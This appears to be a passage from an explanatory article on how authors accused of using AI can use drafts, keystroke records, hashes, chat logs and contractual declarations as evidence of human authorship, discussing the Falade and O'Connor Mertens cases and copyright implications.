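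Two authors' cases in 2026 tested the value of drafts as evidence of authorship. Jerry Falade, a chemistry doctoral student, had offers from 14 bidders for his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. According to *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026), Macmillan's Minotaur Books won with a bid reportedly between $2 million and $2.5 million for two books. Then people who had read the manuscript began saying it looked like AI, and his agents withdrew it on July 29.

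Falade denies using AI. He offered time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book as evidence, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents said they had checked with him about AI use while the book was out on submission. They said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them and that parts of his account had changed.

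The messages are harder to fake than the notes, because the recipients have copies. But friends usually discuss a novel's plot and characters, so messages like these tend to show who had the ideas. They would help Falade if his accusers thought a chatbot had invented the story, though they would be weaker evidence of who wrote a given paragraph unless he had sent it to somebody.

In November, the agent Sara O'Keefe stopped representing Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who wrote the love story *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram and raised concerns. O'Keefe wrote in a letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted from another newsletter, that O'Connor Mertens had given her 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but that "a significant question-mark over the novel" remained. Schmidt wondered why Pangram had flagged the book when two other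 detectors hadn't. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and cites her drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

The publishing analyst Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that such records can't clear an author, because writers can use AI at every stage of revision. How far that is true depends on the accusation. To take invented figures, suppose nine in ten novelists who write unaided can produce a full set of drafts, as can eight in ten who have a chatbot revise each draft and one in ten who generate the whole book at once. The drafts would then be strong evidence against an accusation of generating the book at once, because unaided writers are nine times as likely to have them, but weak evidence against an accusation of revising with a chatbot.

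So Friedman is mostly right about an agent or publisher who wants a book with no AI in it. Her title is too pessimistic for copyright, where the author doesn't have to prove the whole book is free of AI. If the author wrote a sentence in the second draft and it is still in the eleventh, it doesn't matter that a chatbot rewrote the sentences around it. A draft from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be especially persuasive, because a later draft doesn't rule out that a chatbot supplied the sentence.

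### Recording the typing

Several companies now sell software that records a book as the author writes it. 凤凰网科技 names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Some record typing and revisions, and some also compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the file. If an outside service stores the hash with the date, the author can later prove that this exact text existed by that date, without having shown it to anyone.

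A registered hash is useful against a plagiarist who claims to have written the text first. It doesn't help much against an accusation of AI use, since a chapter written by a chatbot can be hashed and registered too. ObraVera's developer concedes that the technology can establish when someone registered a text and who submitted it, but not whether AI generated it.

A record of keystrokes looks more promising, because people pause, backtrack and change their minds as they write. Spero sells a competing kind of evidence, so he has a reason to find fault, but he is right that somebody can copy out AI text by hand or have a program type it. A forger would also have to fake convincing revisions, which is more work than pasting in a chapter. A detailed record therefore makes fraud less likely, but it can't rule fraud out when millions of dollars are at stake.

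An honest author's record can also look suspicious. Writers move between documents, dictate into their phones and retype pages they first wrote by hand. In an edit history, a 500-word passage that appears all at once could come from a chatbot or from the author's own notebook. Dycke and colleagues could trace every word in their study because their volunteers wrote in a single editor that logged everything, but few novelists would agree to work that way for two years.

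Friedman told *WIRED* that publishers and agents are unlikely to adopt certification systems that require extra money or time. Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild, thinks it is unreasonable to expect writers to provide additional proof that they are human, and the Guild opposes making them use these tools. The burden would fall on every writer, including the great majority whom nobody has accused. Keeping old drafts is much less expensive and less intrusive, and it gives authors who use AI a record of which words to claim.

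### Chat logs

A chat log is the most direct evidence that a model wrote something. If "She held her breath and waited" appears in a chatbot's reply to a novelist, and in no earlier draft or prompt, the model wrote that sentence. The log also shows what the novelist asked for, which matters wherever detailed prompts carry legal weight.

Logs and drafts are stronger evidence together than separately. In the ghost story, for example, the model drafted sentence 4 and the novelist rewrote it. Two drafts would show that the sentence had changed, but not who changed it. If the log contains only the first version and the edit history shows the novelist typing the second, that is good evidence that the novelist wrote it.

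A log can't prove that someone never used AI, because they might have used a second account, another company's chatbot or a model run at home. Reconstructing a lost session doesn't replace the original log, as claimants in Beijing and Genoa found out. Users can also edit a conversation after exporting it, so the provider's copy is better evidence, if it still exists.

Providers normally delete conversations some time after the user does, but a court can order them not to. In 2025, a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, and the order lasted until September. It affected a huge number of people unconnected to the lawsuit, including some who had deleted their chats for good reason. A judge in a dispute over three paragraphs could limit the search to conversations about the story.

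### Promises by authors and publishers

When the records are incomplete, publishers must rely partly on what authors tell them. The Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025, and Britain's Society of Authors launched a similar scheme in March 2026. Authors can put the logo on a cover or copyright page. The Guild's rules require the author to have written the text but allow minor help such as spelling and grammar checks.

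Both schemes rely on the author's declaration. A dishonest author could sign one, but doing so creates a written record of the lie and may allow the organization to take action over misuse of its mark. The logo helps readers who want to avoid machine-written books, but it isn't a certificate of ownership. A book disqualified by one AI-generated chapter can still be mostly the author's property.

Contracts have stronger sanctions, since an author who breaks one may have to return the advance. Penguin Random House's contracts require "original" work, according to Publishers Weekly, which notes that the word is ambiguous. It could mean that the author copied nobody, that the book meets copyright's low standard of creativity, or that a person wrote every line. The publisher has also trained its editors to discuss AI use with authors. O'Keefe had asked O'Connor Mertens about AI before taking her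 on, and the agency's agreement prohibited its use. The clause gave O'Keefe grounds to act if she found a breach, but it didn't help her detect one.

John Degen, a commenter on SHuSH's article, wrote that warranties against AI-generated text are becoming more common and make the author and the publisher each responsible for their own part. That division makes sense because publishers use AI too, and an author shouldn't have to answer for the result if a publisher's copy editor runs the manuscript through a chatbot. Hachette says it uses AI for "operational" tasks but not "creative" ones, and admits that the distinction can be difficult.

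A flat ban gives authors who have used AI a reason to keep quiet, and it doesn't tell the publisher which passages it can protect. For copyright, it would be more useful to ask which passages contain wording from a chatbot, who put it there and whether earlier drafts survive. The publisher needs the first answer anyway to register the copyright accurately. The questions should also cover freelance editors and anyone else who worked on the manuscript before the publisher bought it, because an author asked only about their own use could truthfully leave out an editor's.
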